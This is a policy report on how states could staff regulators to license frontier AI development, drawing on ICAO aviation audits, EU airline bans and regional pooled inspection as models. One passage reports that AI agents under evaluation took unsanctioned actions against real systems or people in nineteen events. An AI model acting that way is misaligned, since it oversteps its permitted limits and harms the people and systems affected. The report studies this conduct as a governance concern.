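# Regulatory capacity gaps in states asked to license frontier AI development

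## What a licensing treaty would ask of a state, and which states cannot yet do it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, the ones able to pose serious risks to public safety. Companies in the United States and China build most of them. Legislators and researchers have proposed that these companies should need a licence from a public authority, which would examine their plans before work starts and could revoke the licence later. Airlines, banks and nuclear power stations already need such licences in most countries. Under a licensing treaty, each party would forbid frontier AI development without a licence, and all parties would grant licences by the same minimum criteria.

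No treaty requires states to license frontier AI development. The one binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) leaves it out because the convention's risk provisions cover AI systems in general rather than the capabilities of general-purpose models. There is some interest in a further treaty. The British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) together with a call for evidence on how the UK could help secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027. For now, any account of how AI licensing would work has to be inferred from proposals and from the record of other licensed industries.

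A government could sign a licensing treaty and copy its criteria into national law without employing anyone able to judge an application. It would then lack regulatory capacity, meaning the legal powers, staff, money, equipment and access that a regulator needs to carry out its duties.

### The licences

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest sketch of what the criteria might contain. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole states instead of individual firms. Certification would depend on whether a state had written the international standards into its law and could reliably enforce them. Other states could refuse to import products that contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and refuse to sell those jurisdictions specialised chips. The plan does not strictly need a treaty, since national trade laws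 would supply the pressure, but its three licences show what a treaty's minimum criteria could look like.

One licence would cover the model. Before training a system with more than a set amount of computing, the firm would tell the national regulator what training method, data and hardware it planned to use, and either the firm or an outside evaluator would assess the dangers. The regulator would need the technical means to confirm that the training ran on the declared machines. It would also continue to control access to the finished model, for instance by requiring protection against theft of the weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. A separate licence would cover the firm, which would have to show that its systems are secure and that it had followed the rules on earlier projects. Operators of large data centres would also need a licence. They could not sell computing to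 unlicensed firms or for unlicensed projects, and they would have to account for the advanced chips they bought and report any customer training a frontier model.

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, divides licences differently. A training licence would require developers to present plans for reducing risk and for shutting a system down. A compute licence would require data centres and cloud providers to track their hardware and know their customers. The firm would need no licence of its own, but anyone building a product on a licensed model would need an application licence, with automatic approval where the changes bring no significant gain in capability.

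The application licence matters for small states because software firms that build on other companies' models exist nearly everywhere. Few countries will ever receive a request to train a frontier model, but almost every party to the treaty would have some application licences to judge. ControlAI would also have the regulator enforce outright bans, even on developers below the computing thresholds. One of these bans covers systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, and a regulator probably could not enforce it without testing models.

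Both schemes base licensing on the amount of computing used to train a model, which is a rough proxy for its capability. This is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. In 2023 Trager and colleagues gave 10²⁴ FLOP as an example threshold, while ControlAI chose 10²⁵. Current laws that use compute thresholds set them higher than the 2023 example. According to Schwab and colleagues, the EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, California defines a frontier model as one above 10²⁶, and South Korea also uses 10²⁶ but adds tests of how advanced the model is and of severity. These laws impose duties to assess, document or report, but none requires a licence to develop a model.

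A model trained on 5 × 10²⁵ operations would exceed the European threshold but not the Korean one. Treaty drafters would have to agree on one threshold and keep revising it, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation.

The thresholds for data centres also differ, which affects how many sites a regulator must watch. Trager and colleagues suggested 1,000 data-centre chips, while ControlAI proposes 10¹⁷ operations per second. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) lists ABCI 3.0, a Japanese public supercomputer, with 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips and a peak of 6.22 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. That is about 10¹⁵ per chip, so ControlAI's threshold is equivalent to roughly a hundred modern chips. A data centre running constantly at that threshold would take 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, to perform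 10²⁵ operations. ControlAI's compute licence would therefore cover many sites that could not train a frontier model alone. There is a case for covering them, even though each extra site adds to the inspection work, because a developer might split one training run among several small sites to avoid detection. Trager and colleagues also wanted regulators to guard against this.

### The work behind a licence

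Granting and policing these licences involves seven separate jobs, which this report calls the licensing functions. No regulator yet performs all of them for frontier AI under a treaty. The requirements in the table are inferred, mostly from the duties that Trager and colleagues attach to their licences and from *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024), which sets out what an American licensing body would need.

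| Licensing function | Skills | Equipment | Access to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the law | Legal drafting, with technical advice on thresholds | Nothing unusual | None |
| Finding who needs a licence | Analysis of chip sales, cloud contracts and power use | A register of chips and data centres | Little; customer records from data centres matter more |
| Reviewing applications | Machine learning, information security | Secure storage for trade secrets | Training plans, descriptions of data, the firm's own test results |
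| Testing models | Machine-learning research, cyber security, biology | Large amounts of computing and isolated test networks | The model itself, before release |
| Inspecting sites | Hardware engineering, physical and cyber security | Tools to check which chips ran a training job | Entry to buildings, and computer logs |
| Monitoring licensees | Incident analysis | A secure reporting channel | Continuing reports on incidents and new versions |
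| Enforcing | Investigation and litigation | Nothing unusual | Power to demand documents, suspend a licence and stop a model |

Most states could pass a licensing law sooner than they could meet the treaty's other requirements. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have all drafted bills that would require AI providers to carry out assessments and evaluations, though Schwab and colleagues found that none had passed by the end of July 2026. States could also find the companies that need licences by tracing chip sales and electricity supply. A state without a large data centre needs little more than a way of noticing when a company starts to build one.

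A treaty with precise criteria would let a generalist official review licence applications that would otherwise need an expert. Existing instruments are mostly vague. Schwab and colleagues counted sixteen kinds of test and verification across the twenty jurisdictions they studied, from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) to formal audits. In the great majority of cases, the text named the method without saying what result would count as a failure. If treaty drafters did the same, each national reviewer would have to make that judgement, which a new regulator is poorly equipped to do.

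Site inspection also had a technical gap in 2023. For checking that a model was trained on the declared hardware, Trager and colleagues cited a research proposal, not a working system. Monitoring has a different weakness, which better staffing in one country would not fix. Every incident-reporting duty that Schwab and colleagues found requires one company or public body to report on its own affairs. No institution is responsible for combining these reports, so there is nobody to receive reports of a fault that shows up only across several models or countries.

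Smith would add speed as a requirement across the whole table. A licensing body needs expert staff, money and computing, but speed may be its most important attribute, because developers move faster than ordinary rule-making. Smith was writing about the United States, where even the federal government was short of machine-learning expertise in early 2024.

### What testing costs

Testing is the function whose cost is best documented, because the United Kingdom has funded it since 2023. The AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the British government, has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing, which a state without national supercomputers would have to rent or borrow. According to its job advertisement *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, which closed in August 2026,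 the institute is the largest and best-funded team of its kind in the world.

The £66 million is an imperfect guide to what a licensing regulator would spend. It pays for tests and for safety research, which a licensing body could leave to others, but not for inspectors or enforcement staff. The cost of a good test may also be rising. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported the Institute's warning that cheap evaluations can underestimate what a model can do, and that the most informative ones may be expensive. A regulator with a small computing budget could therefore run the prescribed test, find nothing alarming, and unknowingly license a dangerous model.

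Testing can itself do harm. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the Institute disclosed nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. If the best-funded testers in the world did not prevent such events, a first-time regulator should not run these tests on an office network.

The Institute is well resourced but has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes its access as dependent on developers' goodwill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said that the Institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models before release nor any action when the company and the government disagree about a model's safety. The committee listed ten gaps in British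 arrangements, including the lack of statutory powers to obtain models and to halt their deployment. Britain therefore could not currently meet the enforcement requirements of a licensing treaty, even though it has the strongest testing team.

Budgets elsewhere are much smaller. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) estimate that the institutes in the international network of AI safety institutes have an average budget of 10 million dollars and a few dozen staff each. That average is hard to reconcile with Britain's £66 million, which would make up most of the implied total for the network's eleven members. Either the estimate leaves Britain out or the other ten have very little.

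Fees could fill part of the gap. The American version of ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would have regulated firms fund the regulator, as drug companies help fund the US Food and Drug Administration. But a country with no developer and one modest data centre would collect almost nothing, and it would still need someone competent to handle an application if one arrived.

### What twenty jurisdictions have on the books

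The best recent evidence on how prepared states are comes from Schwab and colleagues, who surveyed nineteen countries or territories and the European Union. None of these hosts a frontier developer by the survey's definition. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry publications for provisions aimed at general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. A language model proposed many of the entries, and a researcher checked each against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the results for every jurisdiction. The team also recorded an absence wherever a completed search found nothing, so the data contain 382 provisions and 205 documented absences.

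Of those 382 provisions, 85 (22 percent) are in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for more than half of the 85, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none. Only six of the 136 provisions on evaluation, the area closest to licensing, are binding. Two of the six put a duty on the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's framework law. (The paper's abstract lists only the EU as having such a duty, which is inconsistent with its detailed findings.) Ninety of the 136 evaluation provisions allow or require the people who built or use the system to evaluate it themselves.

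Eleven of the twenty have set up a body to evaluate AI. Only the European AI Office can act on what it finds, because it supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. The others can only publish their results. Schwab and colleagues attribute this more to the bodies' legal mandates than to their technical ability. If they are right, that is encouraging for a treaty, because a legislature can change a mandate faster than a state can train a hundred specialists.

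The survey supports only limited conclusions, however, because it recorded the powers each body holds on paper and did not measure whether the body has the staff, budget or technical skill to use them. It leaves that question to future work. Formal powers can also understate a body's influence. A Japanese expert told the survey team that companies in Japan treat ministry guidance as an order. The team chose the twenty for their influence on AI policy, so they are not a representative sample of the world. The states left out probably have less in place, but the survey did not check this.

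Galdon Clavell and Magaard provide indirect evidence on skills. They searched for published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia, and found fewer than twenty in ten years. In one case, Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana but could not get access to it, which suggests that expert auditors also need a legal right of access. The audits covered systems such as hospital software and benefit systems, and someone able to do them could not necessarily test a frontier model, but a country with no auditors of any kind would have much more to learn.

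Galdon Clavell and Magaard attribute the shortage of auditors to a lack of paid demand, arguing that auditors appear once someone with the power to require audits does so and funds them. They write for a foundation that conducts such audits, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the mechanism is plausible. By the same logic, a treaty that imposed licensing duties and provided money to carry them out might create some of the capacity it needed, but it probably wouldn't without the money.

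### Developers, data centres, or neither

A state's duties under a licensing treaty would depend heavily on whether it hosts frontier developers or large AI data centres. A very small number of states, chiefly the United States and China, have a frontier developer and would need full capacity in all seven functions. Schwab and colleagues set the threshold for this group at 10²⁶ training operations by a firm headquartered in the country, which excludes France, home of Mistral AI, and Canada, home of Cohere. Other states host large AI data centres but no frontier developer, so their regulators would spend most of their time finding, inspecting and monitoring sites. Most of the remaining states have neither frontier developers nor large AI data centres.

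The number of states in the data-centre group is uncertain because, according to Prabhakar and colleagues, public sources rarely give a complete inventory of private computing clusters. Their own inventory records known facilities and commitments in the thirteen jurisdictions they examined, so it doesn't establish how many states host such clusters. Counting the places where cloud companies sell computing would give a larger but misleading number, because an ordinary cloud region may contain few AI chips. A treaty organisation would probably have to compile a register itself, and Trager and colleagues suggested that the organisation they proposed could track the location and ownership of AI hardware.

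The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues summarise, gives reason to doubt that licensing capacity is worth building in countries where nobody develops frontier models. Leicht holds that the EU's attempt to regulate from outside the frontier has faltered, that no international instrument will bind an American government which treats control of domestic AI development as a strategic imperative, and that states without a developer should focus on governing how people deploy AI. Leicht was not writing specifically about a licensing treaty, but the argument readily applies to one. If an agency trains model testers and never receives a model, it has wasted scarce staff who could have been checking the AI in the country's hospitals and banks. Most of the twenty jurisdictions seem to have reached a similar view in practice, since the great majority of their rules already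 govern the use of AI.

But development can move. The owner of a data centre can build the next one in another country, and a developer can rent computing abroad without moving. Trager and colleagues warned in 2023 that regulation country by country would probably leave some jurisdictions with inadequate rules, and that access to computing was already dispersed. Japan's ABCI 3.0, a public research facility in a country with no frontier developer, shows how little a host state may need. At its stated peak speed, it would perform 10²⁵ operations, enough to cross the EU's threshold, in under nineteen days, and 10²⁶ in about six months. Real training runs reach only part of peak speed, so they would take longer, but the times would still be short enough to matter.

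The evidence for this reply is weaker than it sounds. No licensing treaty is in force, so no company has yet had one to escape, and companies choosing a site also care about electricity, chips, staff and political risk. Trade restrictions of the kind Trager and colleagues proposed would further reduce the incentive to relocate, because a lax state could not easily buy the chips. But those restrictions would also give every state that wants chips a reason to show that it can regulate. The objection therefore largely fails for countries with large data centres, which need inspectors and the power to stop a training run whether or not they ever test a model.

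Leicht's point still largely holds for countries with neither developers nor data centres, where a full testing laboratory would sit idle. Such a state needs a law against unlicensed development, an official who would notice a large computing project, and somewhere to send applications it cannot judge. It might share a regulator with its neighbours, which is known as pooled oversight. Or it might use delegated oversight, in which another state, a private firm or an international body does the technical work. Trager and colleagues imagined an international body that would monitor firms for states that asked. The delegating state stays legally responsible unless the treaty also transfers that responsibility.

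## How ICAO audits weak aviation regulators and helps to repair them

Aviation already works under the kind of treaty that AI licensing would need. States have agreed on common minimum standards, and each state uses them to license its own industry, but many lack the inspectors to do this properly. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets the standards, has audited national regulators since 1999 and organises help for weak ones. Trager and colleagues modelled their proposed International AI Organization on ICAO and the international bodies for shipping and combating money laundering.

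### The duty on each state

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, each state is responsible for the safety of its own aviation. It must issue or validate airworthiness certificates for its aircraft and licences for their crews, certify and supervise its airlines, and investigate accidents. ICAO's Council adopts the technical standards, which fill nineteen annexes. A standard binds every member state except those that notify ICAO, under Article 38, that their rules differ.

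Ratajczyk (2014) argues in *Regional aviation safety organisations* that this opt-out helped the Chicago Convention win almost universal acceptance. The convention had 191 parties by 2014. An earlier treaty, the Paris Convention of 1919, gave its technical annexes the same legal force as the treaty itself and allowed members to change them with three-quarters of the votes. Partly for that reason, the United States and the Soviet Union declined to join. An AI licensing treaty with fixed minimum criteria would have no such opt-out, so it might attract fewer members.

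Other states can refuse to accept a difference even after a government has notified it. When ICAO's age limit for pilots was sixty, France sometimes refused its airspace to British operators flying with an older pilot. Notifying also takes skill, since the regulator has to compare its own rules with every new amendment. According to Ratajczyk, over 70 percent of member states had no working procedure for this at the end of 2013. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, shows progress, with over 60 percent of audited states having an effective system.

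### From 790 questions to one score

At ICAO's 1992 assembly, member states raised concerns that some of them seemed unable to oversee safety. ICAO began mandatory audits of all members in January 1999, according to *ICAO Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)* (2024), an article in SKYbrary, an online reference on aviation safety. The first audits covered only crew licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness. In 2005 ICAO extended them to every annex that deals with safety, and since 2013 it has monitored states continuously through an online platform instead of auditing every member in a six-year cycle. By the end of 2024 it had audited 187 of its 193 members. The exceptions were Somalia, South Sudan, Yemen and three small island states.

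ICAO's auditors examine regulators, not airlines. Many of the auditors are regulators themselves, because member states second qualified staff to the programme. More than 110 auditors took a recent training course, according to the programme's newsletter, *USOAP Insight* (ICAO, 2026).

The audits check for eight critical elements of an oversight system. A regulator needs five of them before it can do its job: an aviation law, detailed regulations, an authority with enough money and people, qualified technical staff, and technical guidance and tools. The other three are its tasks: licensing and certifying, monitoring licence holders, and making them fix the problems that inspectors find.

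For the 2022–2024 audits ICAO used a list of 790 questions. Each question belongs to one critical element and to one of eight subject areas, such as airworthiness or accident investigation. The answer is satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable. The state has to supply the proof. If ICAO cannot obtain enough evidence of compliance, it records a finding and the question counts as failed. The result is the effective implementation score:

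score = (satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions) × 100

Suppose a country builds no aircraft, so 90 of the 790 questions do not apply to it. If its answers to 455 of the remaining 700 are satisfactory, its score is 65 percent. Correcting 35 faults would raise its score to 70 percent, or 490 out of 700.

Every question has the same weight in this calculation, so a missing procedure for amending regulations lowers the score as much as a missing programme of airline inspections. Suppose that 250 of the country's 700 questions concern licensing, surveillance and the resolution of problems, and that it passes 100 of them. It would then score 40 percent on this oversight work and 79 percent on everything else, but the difference would not be visible in the overall score of 65 percent. ICAO therefore calculates a separate implementation score for those three elements and another for priority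 questions, which have a significant effect on operational safety.

### Where regulators fall short

The worldwide average score reached 69 percent in 2025, according to *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge* on ICAO's news site, Uniting Aviation. Across the 159 states in ICAO's ten-year comparison, the average rose from 62.5 percent in 2014 to 68.7 percent in 2024. The table gives the scores for each critical element, with the 2024 results for two of ICAO's seven regions.

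| Critical element | World 2014 (%) | World 2024 (%) | Western and Central Africa 2024 (%) | Europe and North Atlantic 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 | 82.6 | 84.5 |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 | 77.8 | 77.2 |
| Authority with money and people | 60.8 | 72.6 | 71.2 | 78.4 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 67.3 |
| Guidance and tools | 63.8 | 71.7 | 65.7 | 77.4 |
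| Licensing and certifying | 69.4 | 74.0 | 58.4 | 82.8 |
| Surveillance | 58.6 | 63.1 | 48.5 | 76.8 |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1 | 57.1 | 35.7 | 70.5 |

Western and Central Africa is less than two points behind Europe on aviation law and slightly ahead on detailed regulations, but it is 35 points behind on resolving safety problems. Its states have mostly written the rules they need but have much less success making companies follow them. Worldwide, the five preparatory elements gained 9.6 points on average over the decade, while the three that make up the daily work gained 3.7.

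ICAO considers staff shortages the main obstacle to effective oversight. About 45 percent of states do not ensure that their aviation or accident-investigation authorities can attract and keep enough qualified technical staff, partly because airlines and other government bodies pay more. Thirty-five percent have no effective way to guarantee the regulator enough money. ICAO suggests that such states might delegate some tasks to a regional body or another state. They would remain responsible for safety and would still need enough staff to work with that body or state and use its reports.

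An AI regulator would probably find recruitment even harder, because AI companies pay so much for people who can test models. Much of ICAO's scheme could still carry over to a licensing treaty, because its critical elements resemble the functions involved in licensing frontier AI. But no element specifically covers testing models or finding developers who have not applied for a licence, so an AI audit would need new questions for both.

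ICAO's questions also depend on existing detailed standards. An auditor can check a pilot-licensing system against an annex that specifies what a pilot must be able to do. Schwab and colleagues found that most AI rules name a type of test without specifying what result counts as a failure. Until a treaty defined failing results, its auditors could establish that a regulator had a testing procedure but would have little basis for judging whether it was good enough.

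### What follows a bad audit

After an audit, the state sends ICAO a corrective action plan. To close a finding, the state has to resolve every deficiency ICAO listed under the relevant audit question, and ICAO has to verify the evidence. Experts can usually check a new law or written procedure remotely. To check surveillance and enforcement, ICAO generally sends a team to the country on what it calls a Coordinated Validation Mission.

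This work is slow. In 2025 ICAO carried out twenty audits and other activities, recorded 2,862 new findings and closed 985. States had seven activities postponed. One full audit can produce hundreds of findings at once, and the state needs years to correct them, so the gap between new and closed findings does not prove that oversight is getting worse. At twenty activities a year, though, some published scores are bound to be old. Serkan Simitcioglu, who took charge of the programme in 2026, told the newsletter that ICAO should explore time limits for audit results, but ICAO has made no decision.

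Some faults are too urgent for a long corrective plan. ICAO's *Global Aviation Safety Plan* says a Significant Safety Concern arises when a state lets the holder of a licence or approval keep using it without meeting the minimum requirements, and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. The AI equivalent would be a regulator that let a developer continue training a model after the developer stopped meeting its licence conditions.

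ICAO uses gentler language when it addresses travellers. Uniting Aviation's *Ensuring No Country is Left Behind, resolving significant safety concerns* says that a significant safety concern does not necessarily indicate a defect in any airline, only insufficient oversight by the state. This is hard to reconcile with a definition that includes an immediate safety risk. An AI treaty body would also be tempted to soften its language, because a blunt public warning could embarrass a member government whose cooperation it needed.

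ICAO helps states correct faults in their aviation oversight under its No Country Left Behind initiative. Support for Kyrgyzstan came from several sources. Donor states gave staff time and services, and some governments made voluntary payments into ICAO's Safety Fund. The Aviation Safety Implementation Assistance Partnership, a group of aviation bodies, and ICAO's regular budget provided further support. ICAO's account of the project gives no total cost. Since much of this support is voluntary, a weak regulator cannot count on receiving it. An AI treaty would have the same weakness if it imposed identical licensing duties on every party but left assistance to donors.

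### Market bans by the United States and the European Union

ICAO can publish a poor audit result, but it has little power to punish a state for one. Ratajczyk reports that several legal scholars think this weakness led the United States and the EU to set up their own enforcement schemes.

The American scheme is the International Aviation Safety Assessment, in which the Federal Aviation Administration judges whether a foreign regulator meets ICAO's standards. If the regulator fails, its country's airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones. The EU has published a list of banned airlines since 2006, and the list contained 154 airlines after the June 2026 update. According to Le360's *Air Express Algeria banned from European airspace over safety concerns* (2026), 126 of these, about four in five, came from sixteen countries whose regulators the EU considers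 inadequate. Another 22 were Russian, and the EU listed the remaining six for serious deficiencies of their own.

The European Commission uses ICAO's audits as evidence but does not treat them as decisive. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/963* (2016) describes how EU states prioritized airport inspections of aircraft from countries with a Significant Safety Concern. The Commission did not ban airlines from Botswana, which had resolved two such concerns and raised its score to 71 percent, or from Georgia, which had resolved one.

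Algeria's case shows what the EU can learn by questioning the regulator and the company separately. ICAO's audit of February 2025 found serious failings in how Algeria licensed companies, supervised them and dealt with safety problems. The European Commission's *Rozporządzenie wykonawcze Komisji (UE) 2026/1317* (2026), the Polish text of the June 2026 regulation, describes the hearings held that May. The Algerian regulator said it had carried out 12 percent of its corrective plans for operations, crew licensing and airworthiness, and that one airline, Air Express Algeria, had corrected every fault but one. The airline then told the same committee that its corrections would take until the end of 2026. The Commission concluded that the contradiction undermined the regulator's credibility, and banned the airline but no other Algerian carriers.

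Duplicate assessments burden weak regulators. In February 2016 American assessors examined Indonesia's regulator and made seven findings. A European team visited in April, and over roughly the same months ICAO was checking Indonesia's corrective actions. A regulator short of inspectors has to take them off their normal work to answer each set of examiners. An AI treaty could oblige its parties to accept a single assessment, but the states with the largest markets may not trust one they do not control.

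Bans have lasted for very different periods. ICAO recorded a Significant Safety Concern in Kazakhstan in 2009, according to Tengrinews' *Kazakhstan boosts compliance with global aviation standards*, and later declared it resolved. AKIpress' *EU removes all Kazakh airlines from its Air Safety List* (2016) reported that the EU cleared all Kazakh airlines in December 2016. Angola has been under a ban since 2008, though the EU lifted it for two airlines in 2019. One of them, TAAG, has been under heightened European surveillance since November 2024. When European auditors returned to TAAG in April 2026, they closed one serious old finding and made twelve new ones. The prospect of regaining the European market has not been enough to fix the whole Angolan system in nearly eighteen years.

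A ban works mainly through the law, because few passengers look at the list. *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) describes a survey in which half of Europeans knew that the list existed, but only 12 percent checked it before flying. Just 8 percent said they would book with an airline if it were on the list. The ban also has little force against a country whose airlines don't want to fly to Europe. Trade restrictions on AI would similarly matter much less to a state that wanted neither to buy chips nor to sell AI products abroad.

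### Kyrgyzstan, 2006 to 2026

In October 2006, the EU banned every airline certified in Kyrgyzstan. Experts it had sent there the month before found that the regulator could not apply and enforce international standards. Most of the airlines they inspected did not have their main place of business in the country, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kyrgyz Airlines See EU Flight Ban Lifted After Two Decades* (2026).

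The ban alone did not repair the regulator. In April 2012 Murataly Toktobekov, then head of the Kyrgyz civil aviation department, blamed airline fleets that did not meet international obligations, inadequate laws, and a shortage of inspectors and their low pay. In *Will we ever see Kyrgyzstan's airlines back in EU skies?*, Pannier counts nine emergency landings by Kyrgyz airlines in 2011, including the crash landing of an airliner with 88 people on board.

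ICAO's 2016 audit, ten years into the ban, found two Significant Safety Concerns. ICAO's published account describes them inconsistently. In one passage, both involve the certification and continuing oversight of airlines. In another, one involves personnel licensing and the other aircraft operations. Either way, the regulator was letting people or companies use approvals without making sure they met the minimum requirements.

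The repair project ran from February 2017 to May 2019. ICAO's regional office led it under a plan that the Kyrgyz government had endorsed. Experts made eleven visits. Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States lent specialists to train inspectors on site and review their handbooks. Training schools in France, Britain and Singapore offered free course places, and the EU's aviation safety agency helped through a separate EU-funded project.

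The project began less than a year after ICAO declared Georgia's own Significant Safety Concern resolved in April 2016. That concern was about how Georgia certified airlines, which was also one of Kyrgyzstan's problems. A country can apparently pass on regulatory skills soon after acquiring them, at least where the work follows a standard procedure. AI licensing has no pool of recently trained regulators. Few governments have even a testing team, so an early assistance programme would probably have to borrow staff from the same few institutes each time.

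The Kyrgyz authorities made the changes that outside experts could not. They amended the aviation law, gave the regulator more money and let it hire new inspectors. Fifteen inspectors received classroom and on-the-job training. The project also had attention at the top of government. The president of ICAO's Council visited the prime minister in May 2017, and ICAO's secretary general met the prime minister in January 2018. By the end, ICAO considered both concerns resolved, and the country's score in personnel licensing and aircraft operations had risen from 65 to about 72 percent.

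The EU kept its ban for another seven years. During that time the regulator went through a much broader reform, which began in 2022 and was backed by a presidential decree. Kyrgyzstan amended its Air Code in October 2025, and between December 2025 and February 2026 the regulator fully reassessed every airline. The number of active airline certificates fell from 21 to eight.

That drop suggests that the 2019 success was narrow. ICAO had confirmed that the regulator no longer had two urgent faults, but it had not vouched for each airline. When the regulator examined all of them thoroughly, thirteen lost their certificates. The new requirements were stricter, so this does not prove that those airlines were unsafe in 2019.

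A European team spent five days in the country in March 2026, visited the regulator and two airlines, and made 23 observations and 12 recommendations. By the hearing in May, the regulator reported that it had dealt with 19 of the observations and seven of the recommendations. The EU lifted the ban in June but still saw weaknesses in recurrent training, document control and the oversight of some maintenance checks, and it asked for regular progress reports. The Commission also stressed that the government had to keep supporting the regulator and keep its leadership stable.

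Kyrgyzstan had a commercial reason to persist. In March 2026 a state company signed an agreement to buy two Airbus A321s for a state-owned airline, and its chairman named Germany as the first European destination. No one can separate the effect of the ban from the effects of foreign help, extra money and political support, because Kyrgyzstan had all of them by the end. However, two urgent faults remained after ten years of exclusion, and two years of concentrated help removed them. The wider reform came only after the country's leadership took it up.

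### Whether the scores and accidents improved

ICAO has tried to estimate the effect of its audits on accidents. It applied the lowest fatal accident rate between 1975 and 1999 to later air traffic and compared the projection with what happened. The actual number of fatal accidents fell while the projected number rose. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the audits, because aircraft technology and other safety measures also improved after 1999, and ICAO lists them among the causes of the decline. The audits also covered nearly every country, so there is no large group of unaudited states for comparison.

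ICAO's comparison of repeat audits is more direct. Over ten years it found 50 cases in which a state's score had risen since its previous audit, by an average of 20.8 points, and 39 in which it had fallen, by an average of 15.3, for a net gain of 4.9 points. ICAO takes this as a sign that its audits have a positive effect, but a decline in 44 percent of cases is a poor result for a programme meant to build lasting capacity. A small authority can lose years of progress when a few inspectors leave for better pay. Some of the score changes may also reflect ICAO's periodic revisions to the questions.

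Scores sometimes rise sharply after a validation mission. Nigeria's rose from 70.1 percent in 2023 to 91.5 percent after ICAO's mission of April 2026 (Izuora, 2026, *Nigeria Records Improved Aviation Safety Performance*). Such missions mainly recheck faults that the state says it has corrected, so a rise is likely, and a new audit of the whole system would be a harder test.

Critics could fairly object that the score measures paperwork. A state can gain points by copying another country's regulations and writing its own inspection manual, even if its inspectors rarely visit an airline. ICAO's own results support the objection. Among states that adopted or adapted their regulations from elsewhere, 35 percent have no full process for updating them when an annex changes. The regional figures also support it, with good marks for legislation and very poor ones for resolving problems.

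ICAO's separate scores for implementation and for priority questions show when practice is weaker than the law, and its teams visit the country to check faults that cannot be settled from documents. In 2026, ICAO trained its auditors for new questions about how states oversee the safety management systems of airlines and other aviation companies. The training taught them to tell whether a regulator uses a process or only has it on file. ICAO has also set up a study group, with members from thirteen states and three regional bodies, to consider how audits could focus more on outcomes. The group planned to meet between September 2026 and May 2027.

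These measures answer part of the objection. The detailed results show the gap between law and practice, but governments and newspapers usually quote the overall score, which hides it. They sometimes quote the wrong audit. 24.kg's *Kyrgyzstan confirms compliance with international aviation safety standards* reported a 2024 result of 85.76 percent as confirmation of safety standards, but that result came from a separate audit of aviation security and facilitation. Even the safety audit's questions about surveillance mostly ask whether the state has implemented documented processes. The EU visits airlines, which gives it a check on the regulator that ICAO's audits lack.

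Documents would probably reveal even less about an AI regulator. A written testing procedure is weak evidence that the regulator's staff would notice a dangerous capability in a new model. A treaty body could learn more by giving the regulator a model with a known dangerous capability and checking whether its testers find it.

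## Regional aviation safety organizations that pool inspectors

A country with two small airlines still needs people who can judge an engine workshop, a pilot-training programme and an airline's operating procedures. It rarely has enough work to keep each of these specialists busy, and airlines usually pay them more. Many states have responded by joining a regional safety oversight organization (RSOO), a body through which member states share aviation safety oversight. By 2022 more than 160 states belonged, directly or indirectly, to a regional scheme for safety oversight or accident investigation, according to ICAO's *Renforcement des initiatives de coopération régionale* (2022).

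States that could not staff their own AI regulator might copy this arrangement. ICAO has promoted RSOOs for years, but its own papers describe some of them as lacking the money, staff and legal powers to give members the help they need.

### Why one inspector can serve several countries

ICAO's *Safety Oversight Manual* (2011) attributes part of the staff shortage found in ICAO audits to the size of the industry. A small aviation sector may not produce enough inspection work for a full-time expert, or enough income to pay one. Other public services also compete for the same budget.

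Pooling inspectors can reduce the number of staff that countries need. Suppose that five neighbouring countries each need 40 days of inspection a year in each of five specialisms, and that an inspector works 200 days a year. If every country hires its own specialists, the five countries will employ 25 people, each busy a fifth of the time. A shared body could do the same work with five people. Each country would still need an official to check the shared body's reports, so the total would be ten. Travel would add to the cost, but the saving would remain large.

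Pooling may also make inspections more independent, which ICAO lists among its aims. An inspector from another country has less to fear from the owner of a well-connected national airline.

The benefit of pooling depends on where the inspectors come from. For poor regions, ICAO suggests a small secretariat that borrows inspectors as needed, while their national regulators keep paying them. This is cheap, but it adds no inspectors to the region. If every member is short of airworthiness inspectors, each loan worsens the shortage in the lending country. A body that hires its own staff may be able to pay them more than a national civil service could, but it needs a larger and steadier income.

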